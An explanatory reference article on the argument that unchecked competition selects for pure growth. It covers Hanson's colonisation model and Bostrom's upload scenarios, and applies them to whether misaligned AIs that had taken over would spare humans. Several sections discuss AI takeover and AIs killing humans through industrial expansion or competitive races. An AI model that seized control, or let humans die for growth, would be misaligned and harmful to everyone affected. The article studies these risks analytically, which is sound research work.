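# The evolutionary argument that competitive expansion erodes values, and whether it applies to AIs that could spare humans

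## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

The evolutionary argument about competitive expansion is the claim that when agents copy themselves and compete for resources without limit, those that use them for anything except growth are outcompeted over the very long run, until the agents that remain value little besides growth. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled this formally for colonists racing between stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, made a related case about minds that run on computers. Writers on AI have since applied the argument to the narrower question of whether AIs that had taken control of the world would leave humans alive.

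The AIs in that debate are *misaligned*, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended. A misaligned AI might still care about people a little, and that could be enough, because *sparing humans* (leaving existing humans alive in tolerable conditions after AIs have taken control) seems to require very few resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that it would take probably well below a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to refuse to leave Earth its sunlight, even though he estimates that doing so would take a little under half a billionth of the AI's income.

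So the two sides roughly agree that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources. Some people think that competition would put AIs that used even that much at a disadvantage. A commenter on *AI and evolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this worry before disputing it: AIs that put everything into copying themselves will outcompete AIs that care about human welfare, since caring AIs will also want to devote some resources to humans. If that is right, the small amount needed to spare humans would only delay their end.

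### Selection, and how it reaches goals

*Selection* is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable types grow or copy themselves faster than others. It requires that members of the population differ (variation), that copies or offspring resemble the members they came from (inheritance), and that the inherited differences make some types grow faster than others (unequal growth). When all three conditions hold, the faster-growing type's share of the population rises, even if nobody fights, dies or wants descendants.

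*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies that last point to AI. Families of models replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their output, they vary through training, and they compete for computing power and capital. Behaviour that helps them replicate can then spread without any system intending it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) in effect replies that present language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive to survive or compete for resources. That may well be true of their motives, but it doesn't settle whether selection operates on them, because selection doesn't require such a drive.

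A process like this can change how common a goal is without changing any individual's goals. In a population of AIs that run factories and use the proceeds to build more of themselves, most might reinvest everything, while a few hold back a twentieth of their output to compose music because they value it. Copies of the composers also compose. Even if no AI ever changes its mind about music and no rival attacks the composers, their share of the population shrinks with each round of copying because the others add copies faster, and eventually the economy has hardly any music in it.

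Inheritance is stronger in software than in biology, because a copied program can keep its goals exactly. Copying is also faster. Bostrom points out that a copied mind needs no childhood, so a population of such minds could double in days or less. But Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that digital error correction might let AI systems preserve complicated values indefinitely, and that a system whose goals had drifted could return to an earlier saved state. If a population starts out uniform and copies itself perfectly, it has no variation for selection to act on.

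### Wanting resources, and wanting them for something

If the fastest growers do win, whether they "value little else" depends on why they wanted the resources. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares two imaginary agents. A paperclip maximiser gathers matter and energy so that it can eventually turn them into paperclips. A *locust* wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, with no later use for them in mind.

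A locust and a paperclip maximiser could behave identically for much of a race. They differ when going faster means destroying what they reach. A locust that reached a new galaxy would burn it to get to the next one slightly sooner, which would defeat the paperclip maximiser's purpose, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The paperclip maximiser can also agree with its rivals that nobody burns galaxies, but a locust has no reason to join the agreement because it likes burning them.

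Selection acts on how agents use their resources, and their reasons matter only if they change that use. An agent could therefore love music or people and still put everything into growth for now, and the best-known reply to the argument relies on this possibility. Carlsmith also sees a pull in the other direction, because agents may come to value for its own sake what they once wanted as a means. If that gives them an advantage, there is a gradient towards locusts even where no locusts exist yet. He offers this as a possibility and has no measurement of how steep the gradient is. It matters because a proof that agents who put their resources into growth win would only be about how the winners use resources, and a conclusion about their values would need something like his gradient.

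### The premises

Written out, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Many agents act independently, and none of them controls the rest.
2. Their values vary, and they pass those values on to their copies or successors.
3. Spending on anything other than growth slows an agent's growth.
4. No force halts the process.
5. The process runs long enough for differences in growth to add up.

If they all hold, agents that spend on almost nothing except growth end up with nearly all the resources.

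Hanson already made most of this explicit in his 1998 paper. He assumed that colonists' values are diverse or changeable, that colonies are autonomous enough to act on those values, and that different waves of settlement start far enough apart for selection to take over at the *leading edge*, the outermost front where unclaimed resources begin. He also assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, so whoever lands first keeps the site. He granted that other assumptions would be reasonable too.

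Independence and the lack of a halting force are closely related, because a single power in charge could forbid the race. Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level a *singleton*, and argues that if evolution by default leads somewhere terrible, only a singleton could take control of it. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He observes that biologists can use selection to predict behaviour because living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe.

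Assadi counts more things as a halt. Besides a world government, he includes strong coordination among many parties and a strong *defence advantage*, where holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them, so that a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Without any of these three, he finds it hard to see how humanity avoids what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

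Anyone making the argument has to show separately for each kind of spending that it carries a growth penalty, because plenty of spending that looks like a luxury doesn't slow growth overall. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that spend resources on helping humans can beat lineages that spend everything on replication, provided that humans then favour the helpful ones when they restore systems after a shared failure. This result depends on AIs still needing humans, so it gives little reassurance about what would happen after a takeover.

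The opportunity for selection depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contrasts Hanson's settlers, who make short hops and so pass through many generations, with long-range colonisation, which has few and so gives selection less opportunity. Assadi adds that when technology changes fast, a practice that wins at one level of technology may not have time to spread before the next level makes it useless. He thinks this is part of why the modern world looks so free of competitive pressure, and he warns that this freedom could end once technology stops changing.

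### What it takes to reach humans

Everything so far would apply equally to music. To conclude that competition dooms humans under AI rule, one has to add more.

6. The AIs in power differ in how much they care about humans, and their successors inherit the difference.
7. Keeping humans alive is a *standing cost*, a fraction of resources that an AI spends continuously on something other than growth, and it brings no advantage that makes up for it.
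8. Selection removes the caring AIs while there are still humans to lose, and before the AIs find a way to halt the process.
9. AIs with no concern for humans would let them die.

The last of these is the least controversial in this debate. According to Redwood Research's notes, which are otherwise fairly hopeful about human survival, AIs with effectively all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

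The premise that sparing humans would keep slowing an AI's growth is much weaker. If sparing them causes only a *one-off delay*, after which growth continues at the full rate, the caring AI trails by a constant ratio rather than a growing one. The timing is also a problem, because an AI economy would threaten the human habitat early, while it is still expanding on Earth, whereas selection has its effect late. Perhaps AIs could go through very many generations in those early years. Otherwise the argument is about a later danger, in which AIs spare humans at first and their distant successors gradually stop doing so.

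### The arithmetic of a standing cost

Assume that an agent grows in proportion to the share of its resources that it reinvests. A pure grower reinvests everything and doubles N times over some period. A type that spends a fraction f on other things grows at (1 − f) times that rate, so in the same period it doubles (1 − f)N times. If both started at the same size, the spender's size relative to the pure grower is

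2^((1 − f)N) / 2^N = 2^(−fN)

In this reference's own worked example, N = 70, which multiplies the pure grower's starting stock about a billion trillion times. At f = 1%, the exponent is −0.7, and the spender ends at about 0.62 times the pure grower's size. If each type began with half the population, the spender would now have 38% and the pure grower 62%. At f = 10%, the spender ends at less than a hundredth of the pure grower's size. At f = one billionth, roughly the top of the range for sparing humans, the spender ends about 5 parts in 100 million smaller than the pure grower.

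A type's size relative to its rival depends only on the product of f and N. It falls to half its rival's size after 1/f doublings, which is a hundred doublings if it spends 1% and a billion if it spends a billionth. Nothing physical can double a billion times, since about 266 doublings would take a single atom to the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom notes that even settlers expanding at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential.

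However, selection can continue after expansion stops. In a full world, new copies replace old ones, and N then counts the doublings that the pure grower's copying would have produced if there had been room. At one doubling a day, a billion doublings would take about 2.7 million years. That is far longer than a human lifetime but short on the timescale of a galaxy, so a billionth is not strictly safe forever.

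Over any shorter period, other differences between AIs would outweigh a difference of a billionth. If an AI that looks after humans also happens to design its factories a thousandth better than an indifferent rival, it outgrows the rival by almost the full thousandth. Selection then favours the type that cares about humans, but only because its factories are better. The formula also holds f constant, whereas a fixed number of people with fixed needs would take up a shrinking fraction of a growing economy.

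### Pressure on a single decision

Competition can also kill people without selection. Suppose two AIs care about humans equally and are at war, or racing for the same territory. Each could move slightly faster by wrecking the human habitat, and one does so because, although it still cares about humans, it cares more about not losing. The population contained no variation for selection to act on, and no type outgrew another.

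Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes this case in a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He writes that moving a couple of days faster gains an AI society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but can give one actor a much larger share of the total. He thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, even though he guessed in the same comment that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Redwood Research makes a similar exception to its optimism. It says that caring slightly about humans would not be enough if AIs were in a massive industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by protecting people.

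The formula for an ongoing handicap does not help with a case like that, because it describes how a small handicap compounds over many doublings. Here the outcome depends on the effect of a small handicap in a single contest, where a lead of a few days may decide who gets nearly everything or may make no difference.

Both processes can happen at once, as they seem to have done when farming spread. Assadi recounts how farmers could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for it, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Some hunter-gatherers moved away or died, which is selection between ways of life. Others took up farming, presumably without having come to prefer it. Their descendants could in principle have gone back to foraging if the pressure had lifted, whereas an AI that gave up the last humans under pressure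 could not reverse that choice.

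## Hanson's model of a race to settle the stars, 1998 to 2008

Hanson built his model to help explain why so much of the starlight and matter that astronomers observe seems to be unused, which is odd if civilisations often spread between the stars. Astronomers tended to explain this by guessing what advanced societies would be like. In 1984, for example, Michael Papagiannis made a selection argument that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with stable, highly ethical ones. Hanson wanted to replace such intuitions with economic theory, and he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined who gets to new territory first, rather than who survives at home once growth reaches its limits.

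### Seeds and oases

Space in the model is almost empty apart from *oases*, places such as stars that hold useful resources. A *seed* is a craft that lands at an oasis and grows a colony from local material. After a while the colony launches its own seeds. These fly past many nearer oases before landing, so each hop is much longer than the distance between neighbouring stars.

In the model, whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it, because Hanson thought prior claims would be very hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also held technology fixed, reasoning that a civilisation would eventually know the laws of physics well and have tried most of the useful designs. Colonists can still choose how long to grow before launching seeds, how far and how fast to send them, and how tough to make them.

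The central quantity is G, the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver alive to the next place its lineage lands:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

- x is the distance a seed flies between launch and landing.
- T is the time from one landing to the next in the same lineage, in other words the length of a generation.
- v is the seed's speed, so x/v is the time it spends in flight.
- T − x/v is the time left for growing at the oasis. (Hanson counts the delay for braking as part of it.)
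- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up in that time, after paying the fixed cost of a launch facility.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on its speed v and its toughness h. Hanson calls h *hardness*.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip on average. It rises with distance, at a rate that also depends on v and h.

R divided by C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that survive, G. Multiplying G by Q, the chance that a seed finds its target unoccupied, gives the number of new colonies. At the very front, Q is 1 because nobody has settled anything further out.

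Hanson left R, C and A as general functions, without engineering numbers. *Space races* has formulas that give some idea of C. Even if colonists could turn matter into energy perfectly, accelerating a probe to 87% of the speed of light would take fuel equal to the probe's mass, and accelerating it to 99.5% would take nine times its mass. The faster probe must also start out heavier, because it carries more fuel for braking. Together, these effects mean that going 15% faster takes about 27 times as much matter, counting both probe and fuel, for the same payload. Colonists in a race would therefore at some point stop using more resources to go faster and use them for something else, such as extra seeds or a shorter stay.

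### Why the front has nothing to spare

If each colony at the front leaves 1.2 surviving successors on average, one lineage could launch a little sooner, or fly a little further on each hop, and still persist with fewer survivors, perhaps 1.1 per colony. With every generation it would land further ahead of the others. Its descendants would eventually fill the space beyond the supposed front, so the real front would be further out.

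The same reasoning applies to any G above 1. A front is stable only when its colonists have traded all their spare survivors for speed. Hanson therefore describes the leading edge by the values of x, T, v and h that maximise x/T, subject to G being at least 1. The ratio x/T is the average speed of advance, including stops, so it is always lower than the speed of the seeds.

In the ordinary case, G is exactly 1 at the solution. This implies Hanson's first result, that on average one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony, however many the oasis launches.

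Suppose, using invented numbers, that colonies grow at a continuous 10% a year, and that their seeds fly at 90% of light speed and fail at a continuous 10% per light-year. Suppose too that one seed uses as many resources as a colony starts with. If a generation lasts 100 years, the colony spends about 47 of them growing and its seeds spend about 53 in flight, covering 47 light-years. Over its 47 years of growth, the colony grows about 114-fold and launches 114 seeds, of which 113 fail on the way. The wave advances at about 47% of the speed of light.

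With losses this high, tougher seeds are much more valuable. When the risk per light-year is constant, halving it turns A into its square root. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the risk raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises survival to one in a thousand. Hanson therefore says that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million of the better ones, or a thousand of the best. A colony would spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to halve the risk the first time.

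In the model, under the same constant risk, colonists at the edge don't launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow, because until then they gain more than they lose by staying longer. Economic growth on Earth has sped up over history, so Hanson concluded that colonists with the preferences selection favours would not leave the solar system until that trend had reversed.

Biologists have observed sorting at a front among animals. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread across identical artificial habitats. In some populations, they disrupted the process that gathers the best travellers at the front. After ten generations, the undisturbed populations had spread 8.9% further. This is decent evidence that the mechanism works, and works quickly, but only weak support for Hanson's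 end state, in which a very long race has eliminated everything that doesn't add speed. Spread was also 41 times as variable among the undisturbed populations, so luck still mattered a lot to how far each one got.

### What a small luxury costs

The invented numbers also show how quickly a lineage would shrink if it spent on something other than expansion. Suppose one lineage sets aside 1% of its stock at every launch, perhaps for music. If it keeps pace with the leaders, it sends out 1% fewer seeds, and each colony leaves 0.99 surviving successors on average. The front reaches 100,000 light-years from home after about 2,100 generations, and by then the lineage would have shrunk to less than a billionth of its original numbers.

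It can avoid that by waiting. At 10% growth a year, a colony makes up a missing 1% in about 0.1 year, or five weeks. Its generations then last 100.1 years, so it advances about 0.1% more slowly. When the leaders have covered 100,000 light-years, it is about 100 light-years, or roughly two hops, behind them and reaches each place about two centuries after they do. That delay is enough to lose it the choice of oases, though it is still not far behind the leaders.

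An ongoing expense would set a colony back more. A colony that spent 1% of its output on music throughout its 47 years of growth would need almost half a year to catch up, and its lineage would fall nearly 500 light-years behind over the same distance.

Chance hides a handicap of this size for a while. Suppose each arrival is about a year early or late at random. For a single lineage, the accumulated luck grows with the square root of the number of generations, while the handicap grows in proportion to the number. With a delay of 0.1 year per generation, both are about ten years after 100 generations. After 2,100 generations, luck amounts to about 46 years and the handicap to about 210.

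If the lineage diverted only a billionth of its stock at each launch, it would wait about a third of a second longer per generation. After 100,000 light-years it would trail the leaders by about 95 million kilometres, less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Selection at the edge penalises this delay in principle, but it would not decide any realistic race.

### Colonists who fall behind

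Even colonists who do everything right have accidents, which add up until some colonists fall well behind the front. Hanson cared about these colonists because most of the settled universe, and most of what an astronomer might see, would eventually be far behind the front.

Hanson assumed that colonists keep the preferences of their ancestors at the edge. In his equation, the value of landing at some place and time is G × Q × the value of the next landing, and the colonist picks the strategy that maximizes this product. The equation has no term for anything a colony does at its oasis apart from launching seeds, so a landing has value only because of the landings that follow it.

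Given that assumption, life behind the front is a slower and more crowded version of the same race. Later generations stay longer at each oasis before launching. If toughness is fixed, they send out more seeds, and the seeds fly more slowly. Later generations also accept kinds of oasis that the leaders passed over, and they put more resources into finding out which ones are free. If nine in ten oases are occupied, a seed that picks at random finds a free one 10% of the time. If occupied oases look free only a tenth as often as free ones do, a seed that picks among those that look free succeeds about 53% of the time.

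Colonists never fill every oasis, however. Behind the front, each landing must lead to at least one more on average, or the population there would die out. If an oasis can produce at most a thousand seeds, each seed therefore needs at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a free target for the lineage to survive. Colonists also ignore any oasis that would grow below a certain rate. If the main launch slows the growth of what is left, anyone still there wants to leave as soon as possible.

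So the wave leaves very little activity behind it. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. When he announced the paper to a mailing list in March 1998, he summarised the prediction as lone oases like ours in large, almost lifeless regions, along with many used-up oases and crashed seeds.

The "burning" in the title of Hanson's paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", refers to colonists using up whatever resources support fast growth. A star gives out its energy over billions of years, which is too slow for them. Hanson used this to explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. He never estimated what fraction of all resources the race would consume, and the model allows it to be most of them or a very small part.

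### Could anyone stay home?

Readers on the mailing list doubted that the territory behind the front would stay empty. Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between rival regions, so each region would put its resources there and leave its interior alone. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that an interior would stay untouched for very long, but added that it would take a model to find out.

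In 2000, Eugene Leitl raised a stronger form of the objection. He argued that evolution continues after the front has passed but selects for different traits, so either settled types would appear or slower, fitter organisms would arrive and take over. David Blenkinsop called the idea nonsense and asked why there would be no "stay at home" settlers. Hanson (2000) conceded much of this in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, guessing that all niches probably do get filled eventually. But he argued that selection for running has to come first, and that the runners must then still vary enough for some of their descendants to settle. He expected such variation to come mainly from slower waves setting out later from the same source.

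The 1998 paper had raised slower waves of colonists as a complication. A second wave could live on oases that grow too slowly to interest colonists in the first, and its members might have substantially different preferences. Hanson calculated that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume the first reached (0.79 cubed is about 0.49), so one might ignore it for some purposes. A faster second wave would need more complex analysis, and he listed the whole issue as perhaps the paper's most serious omission.

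### The frontier in a million years

Ten years after the first paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* used the model to describe how some of our descendants might live a million years from now. Hanson assumed that by then technology would have more or less stopped improving and nearly everyone would have the same access to it. He also assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, and that neighbouring oases would gain little from being developed together, so a large coordinated territory would have no productive advantage over a single colony. Finally, he assumed that no strong authority would take charge before the fastest colonists got out of its reach.

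Colonists at the edge then spend very little on luxuries. They grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the oasis after their seeds have gone. Hanson said such colonists could still find value and happiness in a hard life, and compared them to wild animals and to most humans in history, who lived near subsistence.

Hanson also argued that an intense race would favour lineages that respond well to bad luck, since a colonist who falls behind may get ahead again later. Colonists slightly behind would therefore gamble, giving up a medium speed for a chance at a much higher one. Some might also cooperate. Hanson imagined "threads", in which one lineage coordinates along its whole path, keeps out predators, and makes sure that its seeds don't aim for the same oasis. Because this avoids waste, a lineage that cooperates internally could take a growing share of the front. In this model,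 selection favours cooperation only when it helps the thread move faster.

Up to this point, Hanson describes the region behind the front as he did in 1998, with abandoned colonies, the wreckage of failed seeds, and no prime resources left. He then changes this picture almost completely in a short passage headed "Staying Behind".

He writes that a lineage can remain competitive at the edge for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of resources at oases that are already far behind. This only requires that a launch leave some resources behind, and that the remaining colonists give up on the race and stay where they are. They can start with very little. In the invented example above, leaving a thousandth of the stock behind at every launch would delay each generation by less than four days. A colony starting from that thousandth could regain its old size in about 700 years,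 even if it grew at only 1% a year.

Staying doesn't have to be common either. If a few colonists remained at only a few oases, those oases would eventually develop enough to send seeds to their deserted neighbours, and the region would fill up. Hanson thought such diversions were likely and would turn the regions behind the front "from dead and empty to lively and full".

The settlers can keep all this because defenders have the advantage. Travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use far more than the conqueror could gain. Long-range weapons might need few resources, but they would destroy an oasis without capturing what it holds. The first settlers could therefore hold out indefinitely. Long after the front has passed, the mix of types in a region would depend mainly on which lineages at the front had left people there, and how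 often.

Selection at the edge works against leaving anyone behind, but only weakly, and some colonists settle despite it. Hanson says these settlers' strategies could be somewhat arbitrary, depending on details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded and varies. He adds that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settler over others, but he doesn't develop the point. Selection at the edge therefore explains rather little about what our descendants would be like in most of the places where they would live.

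Biologists have also found that the types that win at the frontier don't determine what the interior will be like, though for a different reason. *After the games are over*, a modelling study of populations that spread into new territory, found that slow dispersers came to dominate an area long after it was colonised, provided that good dispersers were at a disadvantage in crowded conditions. Without that disadvantage, the long-run outcome was less clear, and fast dispersers sometimes spread back. In that study the population changes because neighbours keep mixing, which is close to what Leitl had in mind. In Hanson's chapter there is hardly any mixing, because the first settlers can keep everyone else out.

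### How far the model reaches

Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He thought that being right to that degree about something a million years away would be very good forecasting. His estimate allows up to a 95% chance that the package applies well to fewer than 5% of our descendants.

Hanson named three conditions on which the approach depends. Colonists' personalities must be stable enough from one generation to the next, there must be enough generations of colonisation, and personalities must vary enough for selection to act on them. If the colonists are software, exact copying would meet the first condition but undermine the third. Hanson partly answers this by suggesting that the race may not need much variation. Given enough generations, one or two colonists determined to win no matter what would suffice,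 because their descendants would come to dominate the frontier. But a founder with full control over its copies might not send out any such colonists.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper by Hanson and colleagues, again relies on selection for expansion and allows that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of expanding. That is enough to explain what astronomers might see across a universe with many civilisations, but it would be little help in predicting what happens to ours.

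The same paper notes that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to this kind of selection, and neither G nor the condition on x/T refers to what a colonist wants. Hanson concluded in 1998 that colonists at the edge would primarily *value* whatever keeps them there, but his mathematics covers only what they do. The later reply about patient agents relies on this difference between behavior and values.

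The model is also hard to apply to people on Earth because selection in it acts on colonies that have already left the solar system, the first oasis. Hanson applied his results about the edge to the start of the process only by assuming that the first colonists happened to have the preferences that selection would later favour. If AIs stripped the solar system for their first launch, they would do so because of goals they had before any racing began. If they left it habitable, the danger would come from whoever stayed behind or came back. In the 1998 version nobody stays, and the stragglers who might pass through are looking for fast growth. In the 2008 version a small group of AIs could stay and defend the system against anyone who came, with almost no disadvantage to their relatives at the front, but the model leaves their treatment of the humans there arbitrary.

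## Bostrom's argument about minds that do only profitable work, 2004 to 2014

Hanson's model describes how colonists behave, but not what they feel. Bostrom took up that subject in 2004, asking whether competition could favour minds that enjoy nothing, or feel nothing at all, in a society whose technology and intelligence keep improving. The competitors he considers are mainly *uploads*, human minds that run as software after a detailed scan of the original brains. Uploads could copy themselves and compete for work without leaving Earth.

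Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far. He objects that the good record may be luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to look back on their evolution would still live on the other 0.1% and see a long run of success. He also objects that traits that helped in the past may stop helping when conditions change, and he gives two scenarios to show how.

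### Minds that hand over their functions

In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more of the other modules and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard.

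An upload can then buy mental skills it used to supply itself, such as arithmetic from one firm and language from another. Eventually it might pay a specialist module to inspect its goals and make its personal decisions. An upload that prefers to do its own thinking is like someone who knits their own cardigans. It may enjoy the work, but it is less efficient and over time loses out to uploads that buy these services. Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only single modules and vast assemblies of them. If none of these is conscious, the society is rich and technologically advanced but contains nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters as much on silicon as on neurons.

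This scenario relies on two guesses. The first is that human-sized minds are an inefficient way to group abilities. If a mathematics module has to fit closely with a language module, and both with whatever makes the decisions, breaking minds up would hardly work. Bostrom grants that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. The second guess is that the assemblies of modules would feel nothing. Carlsmith treats that as an open question, because any agent sophisticated enough to model itself and the world might be conscious. If so, even a ruthlessly competitive society would contain many conscious agents.

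### Minds that only work

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the minds stay conscious but have little to enjoy. People are inclined to joke, dance, fall in love and make art for its own sake because these inclinations helped their ancestors. Bostrom sees no guarantee that the same inclinations will keep helping. The fittest way to live in a future economy might be nonstop, dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

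Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests *eudaemonic agents*, after the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are *fitness-maximisers*, which do whatever produces the most copies of themselves. The two types correspond to the spender and the pure grower in the earlier arithmetic, except that the spender may now be using some of its resources to be conscious at all.

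People in rich countries have fewer children than they could support and spend a good deal on leisure. This seems to count against the argument, but Bostrom thinks it is temporary. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but few people do, because human desires evolved under other conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, evolution would probably produce people who want descendants for their own sake, or who strongly dislike contraception.

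Incomes have also risen because humans reproduce slowly, which has let the world economy grow faster than the population. A population of uploads that doubled every few days would grow faster than any economy, and average income would fall to roughly what it costs to keep a copy running unless copying were limited. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income while letting uploads copy themselves freely would go bankrupt very quickly.

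### Why play and art evolved at all

People in the Pleistocene also did things with no obvious use, so slow adjustment to modern conditions can't fully explain play and art. Bostrom suggests that such activities may serve as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry one, so it reliably signals health. Dancing well, telling jokes or giving lavish parties may similarly prove that a person has energy, wit, wealth or strong allies. If so, these activities brought benefits that outweighed the effort and resources they took, and perhaps they would do so among uploads too.

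Bostrom can't rule that out, but he doubts it. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. They could also prove their qualities more easily. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and an upload could let an auditor inspect it directly. This is the strongest objection to the hope, because an extravagant display is useful only while no easier proof is available. The objection assumes, however, that one mind can reliably inspect another. Even if display survived, it might take a form with no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

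Bostrom writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and that we have no strong reason to think either scenario is, or isn't, the course evolution would take by default. He argues that confidence in continued progress is unjustified because nobody can rule these scenarios out. His case for a singleton applies only if one of these scenarios is the default.

Bostrom doubts that exact copying would prevent the problem. Minds would still change as they learned and exchanged modules, in ways that might be hard to foresee, and the starting population would include some people who would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. This difference in starting preferences would not arise among AIs that all began as copies of one system.

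### A shrinking share or shrinking wealth

Eudaemonic agents could lose out in two ways. They might gradually lose their resources until they died out. Or they might keep what they had, and even get richer, while others grew faster and ended up with nearly all the world's wealth.

Suppose eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers each start with half of all wealth, and their wealth grows continuously at 5% and 10% a year respectively. After a century the eudaemonic agents own less than 1% of the total, but they are still about 148 times as rich as they were, because slower growth alone doesn't make them poorer. If theft, or protection against theft, also uses up 6% of their wealth every year, their wealth shrinks by 1% a year, and after a century they have about 37% of what they started with.

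Whether they survive therefore depends on property rights. In *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper that gives the argument in eleven steps, Bostrom calls such agents "hobbyists". He thought they would lose only in relative terms if property rights were enforced almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, which seemed hard to do. Otherwise, he feared, they would die out. In 2004 he called it questionable whether eudaemonic agents could in the long run stop fitness-maximisers from engulfing them and taking their property. The fitness-maximisers might do this through a coup or by getting governments to pass unfair laws.

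Bostrom had other reasons not to leave the matter to the market. The owners' values might change, or their successors might not share them. Even if everyone wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, each person might leave it to others to pay for them.

Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster even if property were perfectly secure, because fitness-maximisers would take unowned space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. This disaster could happen even if every eudaemonic agent lived comfortably forever. For the narrower question of whether AIs would spare humans, whether AIs seize what humans own matters much more than whether humans' share of all resources falls.

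Bostrom also notes that powers may cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance if they expect to lose by continuing to spend on them. An AI that cared about humans might likewise stop sparing them early because it expected a less caring rival to overtake it. But sparing humans takes so few resources that stopping would barely improve the AI's prospects in a long competition.

### Humans in an economy of machines

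Bostrom brought the argument closer to that case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter is about *multipolar* outcomes, in which several superintelligent powers compete and none controls the rest. In it he repeats both scenarios and compares a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious to a Disneyland without children. He also considers what would happen to ordinary humans.

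Bostrom compares human workers with horses, which lost their work to cars and tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Humans are in a better position because they own capital and can organise politically. If they owned the machines that replaced them, they could become very rich without earning wages.

Bostrom thinks the total wealth of humans could grow even if nobody had solved the problem of controlling AI, provided that property rights held. The machines' share of the economy would probably approach 100%, because they would be superb investors and earn more on their capital than ordinary humans do. But total human wealth could still grow if the economy grew faster than the human share shrank. He is much less sure that property rights would hold. If machines found ways to take human wealth, they might do it very quickly by human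 standards. Humans could also impoverish themselves by having too many children, and in the bleakest version most of them live on meagre savings or pensions.

*Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on the book, finds that version not especially likely. It argues that humans with some capital would do quite well unless they lost too much of it to theft and clever dealing, or multiplied too fast, and it considers these risks fairly small. It doesn't explain why far more capable machines would leave human property alone. A commenter on the post argues that less efficient groups of copied minds would face a similar problem, because they would have to defend their resources indefinitely against military, political or digital attacks by more efficient groups. The commenter doubts that anyone knows how to arrange this.

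Humans after an AI takeover would be in a weaker position than the humans in Bostrom's chapter, who start with wealth, legal rights and some political power. If AIs had already taken all of that, humans would depend on what the AIs chose to leave them. But humans could survive on a tiny part of one solar system, whereas Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose most of what he cares about when they lose the unclaimed resources.

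The chapter also describes a kind of selection in which employers do the copying, so no mind has to want copies of itself. A firm could train a few uploads for years and make millions of copies of the best. It might erase each copy at the end of the day, since starting a rested one would cost less than letting a tired one sleep. It would pick workers who accept subsistence pay and aren't troubled by their short lives. Whether they were happy would depend on whether happiness made them more productive. Bostrom thinks the most productive state might be either joyful eagerness or an anxious fear of mistakes.

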